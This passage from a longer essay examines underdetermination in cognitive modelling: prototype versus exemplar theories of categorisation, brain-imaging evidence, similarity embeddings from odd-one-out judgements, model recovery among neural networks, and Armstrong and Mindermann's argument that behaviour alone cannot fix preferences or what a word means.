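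By 2000, the 5-4 design had appeared in at least 30 sets of results, with objects that included yearbook photographs and drawings of rocket ships, as Goldstone and colleagues note. Smith and Minda reviewed 30 of them in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000) and concluded that exemplar models fit these data better only because they reproduce people's better performance on training objects. In an exemplar model, a training object matches its own record perfectly, so that match always adds 1 to the sum for the object's category. Other models fit equally well if they also include a memory for training objects.

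Suppose, for example, that a person recalls a training object's label half of the time and otherwise uses the prototypes. The probability of a correct answer rises from 0.92 to 0.96 for 1110 and from 0.5 to 0.75 for 1010. This makes the prototype model more accurate overall, but it still predicts the wrong order if 1010 is easier. Smith and Minda's other main finding is therefore important. Exemplar theory makes the qualitative prediction that 1010 has an advantage over 1110, but this advantage did not appear overall in the 30 data sets, and Smith and Minda suggested that perhaps nobody should expect it.

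Robert Nosofsky, who developed Medin and Schaffer's model into its most widely used form, replied in *Exemplar representation without generalization?* (2000). He objected that many of the experiments in the review were unsuitable for comparing the models. He also found the added memory implausible, because it helps a person categorise an object she has already seen but not one that is almost identical.

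Researchers also disagreed about the rule for responding. Nosofsky and Safa Zaki argued in 2002 that Smith and Minda had confused what people store with how consistently they respond. The formula above makes answers probabilistic, but some people nearly always choose the category with more support. Nosofsky and Zaki therefore used a version of the exemplar model that raises *S*<sub>A</sub> and *S*<sub>B</sub> to a power γ. With γ = 2, the model's probabilities for 1110 and 1010 rise from 0.71 and 0.85 to 0.86 and 0.97.

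This change has no separate effect in the prototype model. Each sum contains only one similarity, so squaring it is the same as using 0.09 instead of 0.3 for every mismatch. Only the exemplar model gains flexibility from γ, so if it fits better, it is harder to tell whether the stored examples or the extra parameter is the reason.

Nosofsky and Johansen allow similarity to vary with the situation, arguing that people pay more attention to some features than others and can be more or less sensitive to small differences. With these adjustments, a model that stores only examples can reproduce patterns that other theorists explain by prototypes or rules. The adjustments are psychologically reasonable, but they also give theorists more ways to reconcile the model with a failed prediction.

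The best protection against a misleadingly good fit is to fix the models' parameters and then predict responses to new objects. Nosofsky and Zaki reported that the exemplar model did better than prototype models when experiments included new objects. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the training objects, which either model can achieve if it is given a suitable memory for them.

### Summaries that keep more

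The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1990 that exemplars and abstractions are indistinguishable in principle, much as Anderson had argued about pictures and descriptions. An exemplar model can form a summary when it retrieves its records, as MINERVA 2 does. A summary can also contain much more than an average. If theorists can freely choose both what the summary contains and the process that uses it, behaviour will not show whether people store summaries or examples.

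A learner sorting Medin and Schaffer's nine objects might record how often pairs of features occur together instead of counting each feature separately. Both 1110 and 1010 have the value 1 on the first and third features, a combination that occurs only in category A. On the second and fourth features, 1110 has the values 1 and 0, which occur together in one of the five members of A and two of the four members of B. The values for 1010 are 0 and 0, which occur together in one member of each category. A learner who used these two pairs would have more reason to doubt that 1110 belongs to A than that 1010 does, so she could find 1010 easier without remembering any individual object.

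She could also count every combination of all four features. There are 16 combinations, and a table of how often each occurred in each category contains the same information as a list of the objects and their labels, so any answer that the exemplar model calculates from the list could also be calculated from the table. One might say that the table is therefore an exemplar memory, and that the two models are the same model in different notation.

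They could still differ over what else the memory contains. Suppose the experimenter announces that the third card of the session had the wrong label. A learner with separate, dated memories could disregard that card, but the table does not record which card came third. If people could make the correction, a theorist who favoured summaries would have to add another memory of the session. Barsalou's argument allows for such additions, so experiments can still rule out particular models, but it is hard to infer from them that people have no summaries of any kind.

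Some models store several partial summaries of a category. Wolf Vanpaemel and Gert Storms developed a family of models in which a learner divides the members of each category into groups and stores the average of each group. The five members of A can be grouped in 52 ways and the four members of B in 15, so the family contains 780 models for the 5-4 design. They range from a model that stores every object separately to one that stores a single average for each category.

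Suppose a learner merges 1110 and 1010 but keeps the other seven objects separate. The average of the merged pair is halfway between them on the second feature, so each object's similarity to this average is 0.3<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 0.55. If the merged record counts once, the probability of "A" is about 0.56 for 1110 and 0.75 for 1010. The probability is higher for 1010, as in the exemplar model, even though the learner has no separate record of either object. Medin and Schaffer's test can therefore be evidence against a single prototype for each category without showing that people remember every member.

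The same choice arises in computer models of word meaning. In *When does abstraction occur in semantic memory*, the psychologist Michael Jones (2018) observes that research on categories has largely come to favour exemplar models, whereas most models that learn meanings from text are prototype models. One of these, word2vec, learns to predict a word such as "milk" from nearby words such as "drinking" and "glass", and represents each word as a single list of numbers. If a word has unrelated senses, as "bank" does, its list blends them.

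Jones describes an alternative model by Peter Kwantes that stores a record of which documents each word appeared in and combines these records only when someone asks about a word. It can still rate two synonyms as similar even if they have never appeared in the same document, because they activate many of the same other words. So judging similarity well does not show that a model or a person has stored a summary of each word's meaning.

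### Looking in the brain

If behaviour leaves the choice open, measurements of the brain might narrow it. To use them, researchers have to assume how brain activity relates to quantities in the models. They commonly assume that some brain regions respond according to how well an object matches what is in memory. In the exemplar model, this match is the sum of the object's similarities to all the stored members of both categories, while in the prototype model it is the sum of the object's similarities to the two prototypes.

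The two measures can rank objects differently. With a similarity of 0.3 per mismatch, the exemplar model gives 1110 a match of 2.21 and 1111 a match of 1.51, while the prototype model gives them 0.33 and 1.01. If a region's response measures the match, a stronger response to 1110 would support the exemplar model, and a stronger response to 1111 would support the prototype model. But the response might instead reflect how easy the decision is, or that 1110 is familiar and 1111 is new.

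In a 2013 study, Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love scanned the brains of people who had learned the 5-4 design. The prototype and exemplar models fitted the participants' choices about equally well. The researchers then compared patterns of brain activity during each decision with the match that each model calculated, and found the activity more consistent with the exemplar model. Anderson hoped physiology might provide this sort of evidence, which distinguished models that behaviour had not.

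Caitlin Bowman, Takako Iwashita and Dagmar Zeithamova got a different answer in 2020, using categories of cartoon animals. They designed the task to encourage both kinds of memory and tested people several times during learning and again at the end. In the final test, they found brain activity that tracked the prototype model but none that tracked the exemplar model. In the earlier tests, they found both. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, and the front part of the hippocampus tracked how closely an animal matched the prototypes. The match to the examples was tracked further to the side, in the inferior frontal gyrus and lateral parietal cortex.

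The choice of categories may explain much of the difference between the two studies. On average, members of the 5-4 categories share fewer than three of four features with their prototype, so the prototype doesn't help much in classifying them and memorizing the objects is worth the effort. This fits Smith and Minda's results with small, poorly separated categories.

Even a clear brain signal that tracks how closely an object matches a prototype would not show that the brain stores a prototype. The echo that MINERVA 2 computes from individual memories also resembles a prototype, and a scanner might detect the activity that produces such an echo while a person is retrieving separate memories. To rule this out, researchers would need evidence that the prototype exists before the person has any reason to use it, or a case of brain damage that removed the prototype but left the individual memories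 intact.

### Using both

Bowman and her colleagues' results suggest that one person can use both forms in a single task. In *How do we generalize?*, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), a group that included Zeithamova, asked whether people handle new situations by combining past experiences into summaries or by keeping separate memories and comparing them when needed. They came to a similar view, agreeing that both accounts are probably right, perhaps under different conditions. They also warned against treating a successful generalization as evidence that the person has stored a general representation.

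It is useful for a mind to keep both prototypes and remembered examples. A person needs to remember her own dog to recognize it, but to keep away from strange dogs she mostly needs to know what dogs are like in general. According to one theory that Taylor and colleagues discuss, the hippocampus quickly records individual events while other parts of the brain slowly learn what many events have in common.

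People can also use explicit rules. Taylor and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned to sort lines by length and slope. They could apply the rule to lines unlike any they had seen only when it was easy to put into words. Nosofsky himself has moved some way in this direction, since *Robert M. Nosofsky's home page* lists a 2022 paper that proposes a mixture of examples and logical rules.

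If people mix these forms, the results of an experiment can be hard to interpret even when each model is fully specified. Suppose someone uses prototypes about a quarter of the time and remembered examples the rest of the time. With the probabilities calculated earlier, she will put each of the objects 1110 and 1010 in category A about 76% of the time. A group in which a quarter of the people always use prototypes and the others always use examples would have the same average. A group in which everyone uses a single method that gives 0.76 for both objects would also have that average.

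Researchers can separate some of these possibilities by studying individuals. The 14 people who mastered Medin and Schaffer's faces were all faster on 1010, which would be unlikely if several of them had relied only on prototypes. Repeated tests during learning can also reveal that a person has changed from one method to the other. But a person who switches unpredictably from trial to trial may be very hard to distinguish from one who uses a partial summary throughout.

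Whether she stores a prototype or examples may therefore depend on the category, the task and the stage of learning. Her concept can still be determinate, because there can be a fact about what she stores and uses on each occasion. Using the concept may also change what she stores. Taylor and colleagues describe a proposal in which the hippocampus retrieves several separate memories, combines them and stores the result as a new memory. A person who compares a strange container with a dozen remembered cups today might remember the resulting average tomorrow, along with some of the cups.

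## Choosing the odd one out: 4.7 million judgements and twenty models

Medin and Schaffer tested their models with nine cards and 32 adults. Rival models of people's concepts may survive only because experiments like theirs are small. The THINGS data set contains 4.7 million similarity judgements from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), which is about as large as such data sets get. Researchers have built detailed models from these judgements. They have also simulated data on the same scale to test whether that many judgements would be enough to identify which of twenty models had produced them.

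### Three photographs

On each trial, a participant sees unlabelled photographs of three objects and chooses the one least like the other two. The objects come from a list of 1,854 that runs from aardvark to zucchini. Choosing the odd one out amounts to choosing the most similar pair, and the third object affects which similarities matter. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato. People might pair it with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the other objects are lipstick and a rock, they might pair it with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown.

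The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so 4.7 million judgements cover less than 0.5% of them. People also disagree with each other, and when about 30 people judged each of the same 1,000 triplets, a person's answer matched the most common choice among the others only 67.8% of the time. This figure is a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could achieve by predicting one answer for each triplet.

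### From choices to dimensions

Zheng, Baker and colleagues called their method Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding, or SPoSE. It gives every object a list of numbers, one for each dimension. To find the similarity of two objects, one multiplies their numbers on each dimension and adds up the products. If objects *i*, *j* and *k* appear together, the probability that a person pairs *i* with *j* is

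*P*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*S*<sub>ij</sub>) / [exp(*S*<sub>ij</sub>) + exp(*S*<sub>ik</sub>) + exp(*S*<sub>jk</sub>)],

where *S*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity of *i* and *j*, and exp(*s*) means *e*<sup>*s*</sup>.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, food and redness, and a tomato has the values 2 and 1, milk 2 and 0, and lipstick 0 and 2. The similarity of tomato and milk is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4. The similarity is 2 for tomato and lipstick, and 0 for milk and lipstick. The model then predicts that people will pair the tomato with the milk 87% of the time, the tomato with the lipstick 12%, and the milk with the lipstick 2%.

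In practice, a computer learns the dimensions from people's choices. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible, subject to two restrictions. No number may be negative, and larger totals are penalised, so most of the numbers end up near zero. Using the first 1.45 million judgements, Zheng, Baker and colleagues began with 90 dimensions and kept the 49 that had not shrunk almost to zero. Many were easy to name, such as being an animal, being food or being a tool. The model predicted 63.7% of answers to new triplets, against a ceiling of 67.3% in that test and 33.3% for guessing.

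This result is impressive and leaves little room for another model to predict the choices much better. But a model with quite different dimensions could predict them just as well.

### What the choices leave open

Let *X* be a table of numbers with a row for each object, and let *W* be a table of weights that converts each row into the object's values on the dimensions. The converted table is *XW*, and the table of all similarities is

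*S* = (*XW*)(*XW*)<sup>T</sup> = *XWW*<sup>T</sup>*X*<sup>T</sup>,

where the superscript T means that rows and columns change places. (SPoSE learns the objects' values directly, which is the same formula without *X*.) Now let *Q* be any rotation of the dimensions. Rotations satisfy *QQ*<sup>T</sup> = *I*, where *I* is the table that leaves everything unchanged. If we replace *W* with *WQ*, the similarities become

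*X*(*WQ*)(*WQ*)<sup>T</sup>*X*<sup>T</sup> = *XWQQ*<sup>T</sup>*W*<sup>T</sup>*X*<sup>T</sup> = *XWW*<sup>T</sup>*X*<sup>T</sup>.

Every similarity and every predicted choice stays the same. The table below shows one such rotation applied to the tomato, the milk and the lipstick.

| Object | Food | Redness | New dimension 1 | New dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Milk | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | −1.6 |
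| Lipstick | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

On the new dimensions, the similarity of tomato and milk is 2 × 1.2 + (−1) × (−1.6) = 4, as before, and the other two similarities are still 2 and 0. But neither new dimension measures food or redness. Infinitely many rotations give infinitely many such pairs of dimensions, and asking about every triplet a million times would not distinguish between them.

Researchers also cannot use the choices to separate the size of the similarities from the amount of noise in people's answers. Suppose the formula divides every similarity by a noise setting *t*. Doubling all the objects' values makes the similarities four times as large, but making *t* four times as large keeps the probabilities the same. The same choices could therefore come from people who sense large differences but respond erratically, or from people who sense small differences and respond consistently.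 SPoSE fixes *t* at 1 by convention, which complicates comparisons with machines. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* describes 20 million choices simulated from a vision network that always took the pair with the largest similarity. Choices without noise push the fitted values up, so larger values for a network would not show that it distinguishes objects more sharply than people do.

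A dimension on which all objects have the same value is invisible too. It adds the same amount to all three similarities in a triplet, and this amount cancels out of the formula.

Whether these alternatives matter depends on what a psychologist claims. If the claim is only that people find some pairs of objects more alike than others, the rotated dimensions express the same theory in different notation, like the rotated map of concepts described earlier. But researchers often claim more. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) treats SPoSE's dimensions as the latent structure of human thought. If this means people's minds represent food and redness separately, the rotated version is a rival theory, and the choices alone are not evidence against it.

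### Why the numbers are positive

SPoSE rules out most rotations by forbidding negative numbers. It would reject the rotated values in the table because two of them are negative. In this example it would also reject every other rotation, except one that only swaps or relabels the dimensions. Milk scores only on food and lipstick only on redness, so turning the dimensions even slightly in either direction gives milk or lipstick a negative value.

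That works because each dimension has an object that belongs to it alone. Suppose instead that milk had the values 2 and 0.5, and lipstick 0.5 and 2. The dimensions could then be turned by up to 14 degrees either way without producing a negative number, so infinitely many versions would again fit the choices. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, found the same weakness in simulations with a related method. The method recovered the true dimensions accurately when each object belonged to only a few of them, but less well when the dimensions were diffuse and overlapped.

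Forbidding negative numbers also does not fix the number of dimensions. One could split food into two dimensions, with 0.6 times the original values on one and 0.8 times on the other. The similarities would not change, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The split raises the total for food by 40%, so the penalty on the total prevents it, but a penalty on the squares of the numbers would not.

Both restrictions are assumptions about the mind. Zheng, Baker and colleagues wanted each number to express the degree to which some aspect of meaning is present, which is reasonable for being food or being red. It is less obviously right for properties with an opposite. If people represent hot things as +1 and cold things as −1 on a single scale, two hot things or two cold things have a similarity of 1, and a hot thing and a cold thing have a similarity of −1. SPoSE could represent this with separate dimensions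 for heat and cold, on each of which an object has the value √2 or 0. The similarities would then be 2 and 0. Adding 1 to every similarity doesn't change the predicted choices, so SPoSE would report two dimensions whether people use two dimensions or a single scale.

The random starting point also makes some difference. When Zheng, Baker and colleagues fitted the model 12 times to the same data, they got between 47 and 50 dimensions, and on average about 39 of these closely matched between any two versions. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor that also estimates how uncertain each number is. It assumes that some values are very close to zero and that the rest vary widely, and it keeps a dimension only if at least six objects almost certainly have a positive value on it. On the same THINGS data, VICE predicted 63.8% of choices and SPoSE 63.7%, but VICE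 used 44 dimensions on average and SPoSE 52. About 87% of VICE's dimensions reappeared from different starting points, compared with 81% of SPoSE's.

The difference was greater for a set of 36 foods. VICE described them with five dimensions and SPoSE with 16, although their accuracy was nearly the same, at 69.3% and 69.8%. The number of dimensions people appear to use to think about food therefore depends on the method. VICE's dimensions are more reproducible, which is a practical advantage, but a method can return the same wrong dimensions every time.

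More data would not necessarily pin down a single model. Muttenthaler and colleagues derived a formula for how many judgements a model needs. With their suggested settings, a model with 1,854 objects and 49 dimensions would need about 7.3 million. The formula is conservative, and models evidently predict well with fewer. But it guarantees only that a model's error rate on new triplets will be close to its error rate on the triplets it was trained on, and this could be true of two models with different dimensions.

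SPoSE's dimensions also sorted objects into 23 categories with 84.6% accuracy and predicted people's ratings of how typical an object is of its category. This suggests that they capture something beyond the odd-one-out task. However, a list of 300 numbers for each object, derived from text and a dictionary-like database, sorted the objects with the same accuracy while predicting only 49.3% of the odd-one-out choices.

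### Twenty networks and a known answer

Artificial neural networks trained on images are another source of models. Each photograph produces a pattern of activity in a network's units, and researchers can compare these patterns to compute how similar the photographs are. They usually also fit weights, the *W* in the formula above, so that the similarities match human choices better. They then tend to treat the network that best predicts those choices as the best model of how people represent objects.

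In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) asked whether that inference is safe. Nobody knows the correct model of human similarity, so they couldn't check the inference directly. They used model recovery, in which researchers generate artificial data from a known model and see whether their usual analysis identifies it.

The study compared 20 networks with different designs and training. Some had learned to name what is in a picture, some to match pictures with captions, and some to find regularities in unlabelled pictures. Without fitted weights, the networks predicted between 37% and 54% of human choices. With a full table of weights, fitted to about 4.5 million human judgements, they predicted between 51% and 60%. No network was significantly better than all the others. One of the two best had learned from captions and the other from labelled pictures.

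Avitan and Golan then adjusted each fitted network's noise setting so that its answers would be as variable as people's, with a ceiling of 67.8%. They used one network at a time in place of the human participants, sampling its answers to new triplets from its predicted probabilities. They then discarded the fitted weights of all 20 networks, including the one that had produced the answers, refitted each network to part of the artificial data, and tested it on triplets of images not used in the fitting. If the usual analysis is sound, the network that produced the answers should predict them best.

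They repeated this at 18 data set sizes, with 30 random samples for each of the twenty networks, or 600 simulations per size. Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time. With a few thousand triplets for fitting, the analysis was right less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, which is large for a psychology experiment, it was right less than half the time. The success rate then levelled off and was still below 80% with 4.2 million.

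When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, the rate levelled off near 70%. The analysis did little better on broader questions. Even with 4.2 million triplets, it identified which of three ways the source network had been trained only a little over 70% of the time, and it was about as accurate at identifying which of two general designs the network had.

In every simulation, one particular network had produced the answers, and the researchers knew which. The failures to identify it are therefore a clear case of underdetermination without indeterminacy. They also differ from the problem of rotations, where different dimensions give the same similarities, because here the analysis often failed to identify which network's similarities lay behind the answers.

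### How the wrong network wins

The fitted weights can make different networks nearly alike. In the extreme case, a network has at least as many units as there are images, and no image's pattern of activity is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any table of values *Y*, some *W* makes *XW* equal to *Y*, so the network could reproduce any similarities that the model allows among the 1,854 images. Nine of the 20 networks have more than 1,854 units. As with Anderson's pictures and descriptions, a flexible enough process can compensate for a different representation.

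Two safeguards limit this mimicry. The fitting procedure discourages weights that greatly change a network's similarities, and the test uses new images, to which a contrived *W* may not generalise. Avitan and Golan's results show that these safeguards help but are not enough.

The success rate did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 features and reran the simulations. The change tested whether networks with more units, and so more weights to adjust, had an unfair advantage. One network trained on captions, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly won when another network had produced the answers. For four of the 20 networks, an average of more than one competitor predicted the network's answers better than the network itself did.

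The networks that lost in this way had generally changed a lot when the researchers fitted them to human choices, while CLIP had changed least. This may be because a fitted network produces human-like answers, but in the competition it has to start from its original, less human-like state. CLIP starts closer to human judgements, so it has less to learn. Networks were also harder to identify if their patterns of activity varied along many independent directions after fitting. These findings come from a statistical comparison of only 20 networks, so they are better evidence of what accompanies the errors than of what causes them.

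Researchers could choose not to fit any weights. Avitan and Golan tried this and several intermediate options, and found that the more freedom the networks had, the better they predicted human choices and the harder they were to tell apart. CLIP's accuracy on the human data, for example, rises from 48% with no fitting to 60% with a full table of weights. The extra freedom is useful to someone who only wants good predictions. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes fitting weights of this kind to bring networks closer to human judgement. For that purpose it hardly matters if several networks predict equally well, but it matters a great deal to a psychologist who wants to know which network resembles the mind.

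Avitan and Golan also pointed out that their simulations were easier than real research because the network that produced the answers was always among the candidates. In an experiment with people, the answers come from human minds, and none of the candidates is one. An analysis that always found the right network in the simulations might still, with real data, choose the least bad of 20 wrong models. The exact success rates also depend on which networks are compared, and the simulations covered only this one task.

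### Better questions

The triplets in these studies were random, and good models make similar predictions for most random triplets. Suppose one model predicts people will choose the beetle as the odd one out 60% of the time, and another predicts 58%. It would take about 6,500 answers to that question to pick the right model 95% of the time. If the models predict 90% and 10%, the majority of three answers picks the right one 97% of the time. Avitan and Golan therefore recommend choosing stimuli for which the models' predictions differ, as Medin and Schaffer did with their nine cards, though this works only for comparing models that somebody has already thought of.

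Avitan and Golan also suggest stricter fitting, for example by forbidding negative values so that features cannot cancel each other out, or by allowing networks to differ from people only as much as people differ from one another. Such limits make it harder for the networks to imitate each other. But a limit based on a wrong assumption about the mind could exclude the right model, so each limit needs independent evidence.

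### When a theorem guarantees the answer

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a family of models is identifiable. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, proved such a theorem for hidden "concepts", by which they mean the underlying factors that generate observations such as pictures. They do not assume any particular formula for how the factors produce the pictures. They do assume the following:

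- An observer knows which class each picture belongs to, such as shark or turtle.
- The pictures preserve all the information about the factors, so that in principle one could work back from picture to factors.
- Within a class, the factors that depend on class vary independently of one another.
- The classes are diverse enough to isolate each of these factors.
- The fitted model reproduces the distribution of pictures in every class exactly, which takes unlimited data, and uses no more links between classes and factors than there really are.

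The diversity condition requires that, for each factor, some class has it and one or more other classes lack it but together have all the other factors. Suppose the factors are wings, life in water and a hard shell. Ducks have wings and live in water, turtles live in water and have a shell, and beetles have wings and a shell. Wings are the only factor that ducks have and turtles lack, the shell is the only one that turtles have and ducks lack, and life in water is the only one that ducks have and beetles lack. Without the beetles, every class would live in water, and no comparison could isolate that factor. Zheng, Xie and Zhang give the example of dog breeds that all bark and have fur, so an observer could not use those traits to tell them apart.

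If the conditions hold, the observer can recover every factor that depends on class, but not the order of the factors or the scale of each one. A factor for size might come out as the cube of size, or run from large to small, but it could not be a mixture of size and colour. The theorem therefore rules out the rotations that odd-one-out choices allow. The researchers also showed that some factors can remain identifiable when the diversity condition fails for others.

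The theorem concerns the factors behind the pictures, and people's minds need not divide pictures up in the same way, so it does not show that psychologists can now identify human concepts. To apply it to minds, researchers would have to treat behaviour as the observations, and the behaviour would have to preserve all the information about the concepts behind it. A choice among three photographs preserves very little. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what a good experiment would need, especially people or situations that differ in the right ways.

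### Do language models share human dimensions?

Several recent studies claim that AI systems represent objects much as people do. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about the 1,854 THINGS objects from AI models. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now several generations old. The researchers applied SPoSE to the judgements and obtained 66 dimensions, many of them easy to name, such as being related to animals. The resulting descriptions of objects corresponded to activity in regions of the human brain that respond to bodies, faces and places. Du and colleagues concluded that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones, though they are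 not identical. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2025) reported that models trained on images as well as text matched human choices better.

Avitan and Golan's objection is weaker here because Du and colleagues derived the dimensions from the AI models' own choices, without fitting weights to human ones. This makes accidental agreement less likely. But SPoSE would produce sparse, positive dimensions from almost any sensible set of choices, so the fact that both sets of dimensions are easy to name is partly due to the method. Language models also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains evidence about which things people group together. A model could learn those groupings and store them in a form quite unlike anything in a human head, just as a stored list of examples can produce the same behaviour as a prototype.

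More detailed comparisons also find differences between models and people. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people and language models on about 4,442 words. Models trained without sensory experience matched people on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but not on those related to them. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models were generally closer to people on ten dimensions of meaning, but that all the models differed from people most on animacy, or how alive something is. This is a little surprising, since Du and colleagues found a dimension for animals, but the two studies measured different things. A model can group animals together without relating being alive to everything else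 in the way people do.

A good fit to the THINGS choices is therefore evidence that a model captures which objects people find alike. It is much weaker evidence about which dimensions people use or how they store them. It also provides little evidence about which objects a word applies to, because nobody in the task has to decide whether an object is a cup. Two people could make the same choice for every triplet that includes a mug, a soup bowl or a vase, even if only one of them would call the soup bowl a cup.

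## Separating what people mean from the mistakes they make

Labels are better evidence of which objects a word applies to than odd-one-out choices are, but people sometimes mislabel things. Suppose Nora sees a fox at dusk and says "dog". She may have mistaken the fox for a dog, or she may use the word for foxes too. An observer who wants to know what she means by "dog" has to decide which of her labels are mistakes, and so needs a model of how she makes mistakes.

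AI researchers have studied a very similar problem, which is how to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that any behaviour fits any preferences if the observer assumes nothing about how well people plan. They also argued that favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

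### Any preferences fit any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for using a person's behaviour to infer what they want. Most of these methods assume that people choose the best available action, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, because they forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and hold false beliefs. Taken literally, the assumption implies that people who drive without a seat belt prefer the extra danger.

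Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treated behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. A policy π lists what a person does in every state she could be in. A reward function *R* scores each action in each state between −1 and 1, according to how much she wants it. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all her biases and limitations. The planner and the reward function together explain her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

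The observer in their argument already knows the person's whole policy π, so watching her for longer would not help. For every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* that gives *p*(*R*) = π, namely the one that produces π whatever the reward function is. To rule out this planner, the observer would have to give the person a different reward function and see whether she acted differently. But she has only one, and making her hungry or full would not change it, because those are states her policy already covers.

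This ambiguity is worse than two that researchers already knew about. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change which actions are best, so it only changes the notation. Some reward functions recommend the same actions in one environment but different actions in another. An observer could tell them apart by watching a perfect planner in enough environments, but more environments may not help if the planner is imperfect.

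The result matters for an AI system that tries to help people get what they want. The system's regret is the reward it loses by not acting in the best possible way. Armstrong and Mindermann applied an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The system cannot rule out that reward function, because the person's behaviour is consistent with every reward function.

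### Why simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores the reward function seems contrived, and a preference for simple explanations might appear to rule it out. Suppose Nora always takes an apple from the office kitchen at noon and a bag of crisps at midnight. A natural explanation is that she prefers apples but takes the saltiest snack when tired. The table compares this explanation with four others that fit her behaviour equally well.

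| Planner | Reward function | What Nora is like |
|---|---|---|
| Does what she actually does, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing in particular |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she wants least |
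| Highest reward by day, saltiest snack at night | 1 for apples, 0 for crisps | She prefers apples but gives in at night |
| Lowest reward by day, saltiest snack at night | −1 for apples, 0 for crisps | She prefers crisps but chooses badly at noon |

The top three rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which anyone can construct for any policy. They are (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0), (*p*<sub>g</sub>, *R*<sub>π</sub>) and (−*p*<sub>g</sub>, −*R*<sub>π</sub>), where *p*<sub>g</sub> is the "greedy" planner, which chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.

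The bottom row reverses the natural explanation. For any planner *p*, the negative planner −*p* maps each reward function to the behaviour that *p* produces for the opposite reward function, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Replacing *R* with −*R* gives −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. Every explanation of the person's behaviour therefore has an alternative that fits equally well and gives the person the opposite desires.

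To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce any of the degenerate pairs. If the shortest program for Nora's policy has 10,000 bits and each conversion adds at most 100, every pair that fits needs at least 9,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 10,100. Reversing an explanation also adds little to its length, since it takes only two minus signs.

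As with the rules about cups, length depends on the language, and someone could design a programming language in which the natural explanation of Nora's snacks is the single character "0". An explanation's lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restricted their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions are short. They acknowledged that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The restriction seems mild to me, because any ordinary language can express a minus sign or pick the largest of several numbers in a line or two. The natural explanation would be shortest only in a language designed to favour it.

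Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the explanations people find reasonable are considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to specify the strength of every such effect. People's judgements about what is irrational also differ between cultures, and the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. An account of someone's biases therefore contains information about whoever wrote it. This is the least rigorous part of the paper, but the main conclusion does not depend on it. The degenerate pairs are always close to the minimum length, so a reasonable explanation can at best tie with them.

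They concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Behaviour alone cannot supply these. People judge one another's desires and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

An observer might also learn something from evolution or the brain. It is safe to assume, for example, that people generally dislike being hungry. Armstrong and Mindermann discussed attempts to explain biases as efficient uses of limited brainpower in the environments where people evolved. They objected that this wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

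### The fox at dusk

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about preferences, and the application of their argument to concepts is mine. Let *L* be a complete table of Nora's answers to the question "Is this a dog?" for every object in every viewing condition. A hypothesis about Nora consists of a set *C*, the things her word "dog" applies to, and an error process *e*, which turns such a set into answers. The hypothesis fits her answers if *e*(*C*) = *L*. Every set fits with some error process, because one possible process produces *L* whatever set it is given. Her answers are therefore consistent with her meaning "teapot" by "dog" and being wrong nearly every time she uses the word.

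Other rival hypotheses are more plausible. Suppose Nora always calls dogs "dog", and always calls foxes "dog" at dusk but never in daylight. At least four hypotheses fit this behaviour.

| What "dog" applies to | When Nora is wrong |
|---|---|
| Dogs | About foxes at dusk |
| Dogs and foxes | About foxes in daylight |
| Dogs in daylight, dogs and foxes at dusk | Never |
| Everything except dogs | About everything except foxes at dusk |

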